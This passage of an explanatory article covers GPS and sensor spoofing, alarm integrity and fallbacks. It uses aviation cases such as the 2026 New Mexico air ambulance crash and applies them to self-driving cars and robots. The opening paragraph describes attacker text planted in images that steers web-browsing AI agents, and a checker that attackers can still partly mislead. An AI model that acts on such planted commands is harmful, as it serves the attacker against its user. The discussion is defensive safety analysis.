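A second model therefore provides some evidence, but how much depends on its inputs. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a safeguard for web-browsing agents in which one step states the command in the suspicious text, and another compares that command with the user's instruction without seeing the image. The comparison step is harder to mislead with a picture, but it still receives words that came from the attacker. The sign's text would not reach a checker that saw only the operator's command and the proposed plan, but that checker would also reject a justified detour around a closed road.

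A check that does not process text is more independent. In the robotic car experiment, a distance sensor would have measured the vehicle ahead regardless of the sign's text, and a fixed rule could have blocked the command to proceed. Such a rule prevents collisions but would not stop a car from taking a wrong turn onto a clear road or a robot from putting fruit in the wrong basket.

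## What happens after an alarm

A fixed rule can respond to a suspicious input by blocking a dangerous command, but the vehicle or robot still has to do something next. The alarm may also be false or come too late. Aviation has precise rules for how good a warning must be, and airliners now encounter interference often enough to provide examples of what happens after a warning.

### How aviation specifies trust in a position

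Four quantities determine whether an aircraft may rely on a position:

- The alert limit is the largest error that is acceptable in the current phase of flight.
- The time to alert is the longest that an error may exceed this limit before the crew gets a warning.
- The integrity risk is the permitted probability that an error exceeds the limit for longer than that without a warning.
- The protection level is the bound on the error that the receiver computes during the flight.

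The first three come from a standard. The protection level changes with the satellites in view, and if it doesn't stay below the alert limit, the crew may have to give up a position that is accurate.

For a GPS approach that guides the aircraft sideways but not vertically, international standards set an alert limit of 556 metres, a time to alert of 10 seconds and an integrity risk of one in 10 million per hour. For a precision approach in poor visibility, the alert limits are 40 metres sideways and at most 35 metres vertically, and the time to alert is 6 seconds.

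Nobody can test a receiver for long enough to observe a risk of one in 10 million, so engineers calculate it by multiplication. Suppose that a dangerous satellite fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and that RAIM misses one such fault in 1,000:

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

The first factor, the probability of a fault, comes from records of satellite failures, and no such record exists for attacks. During a spoofing attack, that probability is 1. If the false pseudoranges agree with one another, RAIM misses the attack every time, so the second factor, the probability of a missed detection, is also 1. The protection level can stay small throughout, as the receiver's error estimate did in Baweja's recording while its time was wrong by a millisecond.

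Murphy (2026), in *GNSS RFI*, a Boeing presentation on radio frequency interference, writes that several systems on an airliner compare GPS with other sensors. Engineers designed these comparisons for signal failures, and Murphy acknowledges that their effectiveness is "unquantified for spoofing".

Most AI studies instead report a detection rate, which is the share of attacks or false readings that a detector flags. This rate does not show how large the missed errors were or whether the alarms came in time. The simulated car drove through a red light when its position was three metres off, but not when it was two metres off, so a sensible alert limit would be two metres. A false position drifting at half a metre per second reaches that limit in four seconds. The detector by Sabir and colleagues took 3.5 seconds on average on familiar drives, which would be just fast enough. On its third collection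 of drives, it detected both attacks, a perfect detection rate, but took 35 seconds on average, which would be half a minute too late.

### False alarms across a fleet

The Stanford team's target of one false alarm per million seconds, or one every 12 days, applies to a single receiver. In a fleet of 100,000 vehicles running around the clock, it means

$$100{,}000 \times 86{,}400 \times 10^{-6} = 8{,}640$$

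false alarms a day. If ten real attacks occur each day and the detectors catch them all, only about one alarm in 900 is real. A better detection rate cannot improve this, since it is already perfect.

If each vehicle runs for only an hour a day, the fleet produces 360 false alarms daily, and one alarm in 37 is real. For half of all alarms to be real in the fleet that never stops, each vehicle could have only one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The published AI detectors have far higher false alarm rates. ADoPT wrongly flagged 4.5% of normal LiDAR scans, so at ten scans per second the same fleet would produce 45,000 false alarms a second.

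The right response depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, as well as how likely the alarm is to be real. If one alarm in 900 is real, stopping the vehicle is worthwhile only if ignoring an attack would do about 900 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. That could be the case on a crowded street but not on a motorway, where stopping is itself dangerous. Slowing down slightly does much less harm, so weaker evidence can justify it.

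A fleet operator can also compare alarms from different vehicles. Felux and colleagues do this with aircraft, and count a false location as spoofing only when several aircraft report it. Suppose the 100,000 vehicles drive in 1,000 groups of 100, each in one neighbourhood. A group produces an average of 0.006 false alarms per minute, and the chance of three or more in a given minute is about one in 28 million. Such a cluster would occur about 19 times a year across the whole fleet. But the calculation treats false alarms as independent, and low sun or heavy rain would trigger many at once. This method would also miss an attack on a single car.

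### What false GPS reached on Boeing's aircraft

Detection is the first of four tasks. The system also has to exclude the bad input from everything that uses it, recover a correct estimate, and use a safe fallback until it has one. Airliners have often completed one task and failed at the next.

According to Felux and colleagues, most passenger aircraft detect spoofing effectively and leave GPS out when they calculate their position. Large deviations from the intended route have been very rare. But airliners use GPS for much more than following a route. Murphy lists false terrain warnings, wrong guidance on the pilots' head-up displays, incorrect weather displays, lost text messages between pilots and controllers, and failed log-ons to satellite communications. Many functions also take the date and time from GPS without checking them against another source.

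Excluding GPS from one system leaves it active in others. AIN's *GNSS jamming and spoofing events present growing danger* (2024) quotes a notice that the cargo airline UPS sent its pilots. UPS warned that turning off GPS updates in the flight management computer would not protect the terrain warning system, which could keep using a false GPS altitude. That system might then give false warnings during the spoofing or at any time afterwards.

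Boeing's monitoring shows how often receivers recover. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes software in the aircraft's maintenance system that looks for seven symptoms: too few tracked satellites, a receiver that has stopped navigating, a poor estimate of vertical accuracy, and shifts in horizontal position, altitude, date or time. Any one sets a flag labelled "GPS DATA DISAGREE", which clears after 20 minutes without symptoms. The software has produced over 1.3 million reports from more than 1,000 aircraft.

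Between August 2025 and January 2026, about 31% of affected Boeing 777 and 787 flights lost signals and also showed wrong positions and wrong dates or times. Only 37% of those flights landed with both GPS receivers fully recovered, compared with nearly 81% of the 28% that only lost signals. Lost signals suggest jamming and the other symptoms suggest spoofing, so the figures fit the view that false data does more lasting damage than missing data. Flights with all the symptoms may also have spent longer in areas with interference or landed inside them, which could explain some of the difference.

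Murphy reports a much higher recovery rate, 92%, but for an earlier period and counted differently, so the two figures don't show that recovery has become worse.

The effects of spoofing can last for thousands of kilometres. Felux and colleagues examined 397 flights from Europe to America that had been spoofed over the Black Sea in the summer of 2024. When they reached the Atlantic, one in ten was still broadcasting that its navigation performance was severely reduced. Some avionics apparently need a restart before they work properly again.

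Boeing has issued bulletins to crews and revised its maintenance instructions and checklists. Murphy lists new software as still in progress for the receivers, the terrain warning system and the filter that combines GPS with inertial sensors. Airlines can have the monitor's findings relayed to the cockpit, where the crew can compare the GPS altitudes with the barometric altitude, and the aircraft's time with a time sent from the ground. The monitor locates the aircraft with an inertial position that GPS never corrects, so the position drifts but a spoofer cannot corrupt it.

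An antenna that suppresses signals from a jammer's direction can also slightly distort the genuine satellite signals. Murphy calls protecting integrity while such an antenna is active a major issue.

### What crews do

*GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance*, published for pilots, suggests that crews hold a briefing about 45 minutes before they reach an area with spoofing. It also advises them to watch the aircraft's clock for jumps and to consider declining shortcuts so that they stay on routes marked by ground beacons. Spoofing now typically begins with a period of jamming, which gives the crew some warning.

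After an alarm, pilots can fall back on ground beacons and air traffic controllers. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* describes interference around Dallas in 2022 that the agency attributes to spoofing. Pilots relied on ground-based navigation and radar guidance, and more than 230 flights departed late. A fallback can thus keep flights safe but considerably reduce capacity.

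Flights stop when there is no fallback. Interference at Tartu in Estonia in 2024 made the airport's GPS approaches unusable, and commercial flights ceased for weeks until the airport could offer an approach based on ground equipment. African Pilot's *EASA and IATA publish comprehensive plan to mitigate risks of GNSS interference* reports that the plan, by Europe's aviation safety agency and the airline association IATA, calls for keeping a minimum network of traditional beacons. These beacons look redundant in normal times, but they make an alarm useful by giving pilots another way to navigate.

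### False terrain warnings

An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a map of the ground and warns the pilots to climb if a collision seems close. Pilots are trained to respond immediately. False GPS data can trigger the warning far from any mountain, and a sudden climb in busy airspace may bring the aircraft close to another one. Murphy reports that a European task force considers this the most severe cockpit risk from spoofing.

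Repeated false warnings create a second danger because, as Felux and colleagues point out, they can erode pilots' trust and lead them to respond late, or not at all, to a real one. A crew that has heard 20 false warnings in a month has good reason to doubt the next, but climbing unnecessarily is far less dangerous than ignoring a real warning.

The crew guidance deals with this by having pilots agree in advance how to respond to a warning during cruise. This is safe because a barometric altimeter reading of 35,000 feet is independent evidence that the aircraft is above every mountain on Earth. On a night approach between hills, the altimeter provides no such evidence, and pilots who still ignore warnings out of habit could crash. The rule for overriding an alarm should therefore depend on what other instruments show at that moment, not on how often the alarm has been wrong before.

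### The New Mexico crash

On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance crashed in the Capitan Mountains of New Mexico, killing two pilots and two flight nurses. The twin-engine Beech C90 was on its way from Roswell to Ruidoso to collect a patient. The US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. The US National Transportation Safety Board sets out the sequence in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026):

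1. Shortly after midnight, a controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot reported that the aircraft had lost GPS and asked for a heading.
2. The crew first requested an approach that relies on GPS, then changed to the airport's instrument landing system, which uses radio beams from the ground.
3. At about 00:05 the controller's supervisor asked the military to stop jamming. By 00:07:34 the aircraft's position broadcasts were back to their normal frequency.
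4. At 00:08 the crew reported that they could see Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them to approach visually. The mountains lay between the aircraft and the airport.
5. At about 00:10 the supervisor told the military that it could resume jamming, and the broadcasts became sparse again.
6. The aircraft descended to about 9,400 feet, climbed for some 40 seconds, and hit the mountainside at 9,950 feet. The highest ground there is at 10,201 feet.

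The preliminary report does not give a cause. ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) quotes the retired airline pilot John Cox, who thinks there must be "more to it" than the loss of GPS and asks why pilots who could see the runway would fly into a mountain. The crew had reported seeing Ruidoso from 31 miles away, but on a clear, moonless night they could have seen the lit town without seeing the unlit ridge in front of it.

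The pilots' briefing included a notice of the jamming, with its times and area. *GPS Jamming, Stop Buzzer, and the Crash Near Sierra Blanca*, a post on the aviation safety blog Fear of Landing, suggests that they probably didn't take it in, because such briefings can run to 50 or 100 pages of mostly unimportant notices. This is the blog's opinion, but the problem it describes is the same as with too many false alarms.

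Other navigation was also available. The controller offered headings and was lining the aircraft up for the instrument landing system. However, the airport allows its two instrument approaches only if the crew has the local altimeter setting, and its automated weather station was out of service. It is unclear whether the crew could have obtained the setting another way, so the instrument landing system may not have been a usable fallback.

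The jamming may have been a safety measure. The University of Texas team that built the early spoofers has taken part in tests at the nearby White Sands range. Todd Humphreys, head of the Radionavigation Laboratory, explains in its *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) that some of these tests involve spoofing, and that the Army places jammers around the range to keep the false signals from misleading civilian aircraft. He thinks the air ambulance probably encountered this jamming. If so, the Army chose to leave aircraft with no GPS position rather than a wrong one, which is sensible only if they can navigate without GPS.

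*Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident* (Walsh, 2026) reported in August that investigators had still not determined a probable cause of the crash. That month, New Mexico's members of Congress demanded answers from the Pentagon (Jones, 2026, *NM lawmakers demand answers from Pentagon after fatal medical flight crash*). The final report is due in 2027.

### People as the last check

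The crew in New Mexico knew that GPS had failed. Spoofing is harder for people to catch because they have to notice that a working display is wrong. The trade magazine Carrier Management describes a 2018 study, *All Your GPS Are Belong to Us*, in which researchers gave 40 drivers false directions and 38 followed them to the wrong place. The researchers chose false positions so that the spoken directions also fitted the real roads, and a driver told to turn left would find a left turn.

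Forty people are a small sample, but the result makes it unlikely that drivers usually notice the error. It is consistent with the grounding of the Royal Majesty, whose officers explained away the contrary evidence in front of them. The result does not show what people would do after a clear alarm. A crew has an easier task when a display shows two disagreeing altitudes side by side, as Boeing's does, than when they must notice the error unaided.

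### What a car, drone or robot can fall back on

A car can stop, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. This makes the fourth premise of the argument from navigation, that an alarm leaves something safe to do, easier to satisfy for cars in some ways. But each fallback needs some information of its own:

| System | Possible fallback | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Beacons, inertial sensors, headings from controllers | Ground equipment and a working radio |
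| Small drone | Land where it is | Its height, and clear ground below |
| Self-driving car | Slow down, leave the traffic lane, stop | The position of the lane and of nearby traffic |
| Robot arm | Stop moving | Usually nothing, unless it is holding something dangerous |

An emergency procedure can't serve as a fallback if it depends on the suspect sensor. A drone's usual fallback is to fly home, which can fail when GPS does. The Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), which two US government agencies issued after the New Mexico crash, warns that interference can disable a drone's return-to-home function, its obstacle avoidance and the software that keeps it out of forbidden areas.

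For cars, the engineering standard SAE J3016 defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue. At lower levels of automation a person may have to take over, while a fully driverless car must reach this condition itself. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, the car normally asks the driver to take over and waits at least ten seconds. If the driver does not respond, it brakes in its lane, generally at no more than 4 m/s². Starting at 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres during the wait and another 163 metres while braking, so it still has to follow the lane for 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre. The regulation lets the car start braking sooner after a severe failure, but the braking alone takes nine seconds.

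A car that stops relying on its cameras therefore needs another way to stay in its lane for that long. It could use its inertial sensors and the last lane markings it accepted as valid, or a LiDAR that the attacker has not interfered with. If the alarm shows only that the camera and LiDAR disagree, the car has no basis for choosing between them. Slowing down and taking the more cautious interpretation of each sensor's data is safer than relying on one sensor.

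One design, the Simplex architecture, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can analyse thoroughly. The complex controller is normally in control, and a monitor switches to the simple one while it can still keep the system safe. This helps against false inputs only if the monitor and the simple controller have trustworthy measurements. If both receive the same spoofed position, both could make the wrong decision with no sign of error.

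Other designs try to recover instead of stopping. Choi and colleagues, whose detector served as the comparison for SAVIOR, later proposed replacing an attacked sensor with a software model that predicts what the sensor should read. Another method, checkpointing, stores earlier estimates of the vehicle's state. After an alarm, the software returns to an estimate from before the attack and calculates the current state from it, using the recorded controls or data from the motion sensors.

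Checkpointing has to go back at least as far as the attack's start, so a late alarm makes recovery worse. With a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², and an otherwise perfect starting point, the recovered position is off by the following amounts:

| Time from start of attack to alarm | Position error after recovery |
|---|---|
| 3.5 seconds | 0.06 metres |
| 19 seconds | 1.8 metres |
| 35 seconds | 6.1 metres |

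These times are the average delays of Sabir and colleagues' detector on its three collections of drives. After the longest delay, the recovered position would already be off by more than the three metres that sent the simulated car through a red light. The error keeps growing until the car finds a trustworthy landmark. This kind of recovery can get a car through a short attack or a controlled stop, but not a long journey.

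Limiting what any one input can do also helps. In 2019 the security company Regulus Cyber said that it had spoofed the GPS signal to a Tesla while a driver-assistance feature was choosing motorway exits. The car was three miles from its exit but behaved as if it were 500 feet away, braked abruptly and turned off the road. Regulus sold protection against such attacks and had mounted an antenna on the car's roof, and Tesla dismissed the test as marketing. Carrier Management notes that Tesla's cars did not use GPS to control the steering. A false position could therefore make the car take the wrong exit, but it could not directly steer the car out of its lane.

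### Alarms that an attacker wants

If a car stops whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it by making them disagree, which is easier than deceiving it. A clumsy forgery that fails every check will work, whereas deceiving the car would require a false car with a realistic shadow, a believable history and a matching picture in the camera. The forgery also doesn't have to appear within five metres of the car, which Zhang and colleagues consider difficult to achieve against modern LiDARs. Scattered false points, which Sato and colleagues could produce even in newer LiDARs, might be enough.

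In San Francisco in 2023, protesters immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, exploiting the cars' cautious response without any electronics. The designers could not simply remove this response, because a car that drove off with a cone on its bonnet might be unsafe.

The damage also grows with the number of vehicles affected. Ordinary false alarms are scattered over time and place, but one jammer can reach every car at a junction. If they all stop in their lanes, they block one another and ambulances. Stopping in a tunnel or on a level crossing is worse than slowing down or driving on to a safer place.

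Designers can reduce the attacker's gain by making the response proportionate. A car might only slow down when its sensors disagree about a distant object, and stop when they disagree about something directly ahead. Loss of GPS alone need not stop a car that can follow its lane and find its position from LiDAR. These rules give up some protection, since an attacker who knows them can try to cause only the disagreements that lead to a mild response.

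The rule for ending an alarm also matters. Boeing's flag clears after 20 minutes without symptoms. This delay does no harm because the flag only informs people. If a driverless car had to stay parked until such a flag cleared, an attacker could keep it there all day with a few seconds of interference every 19 minutes. A shorter wait would free the car sooner, but an attacker could then more easily get it back into traffic by pausing the attack.
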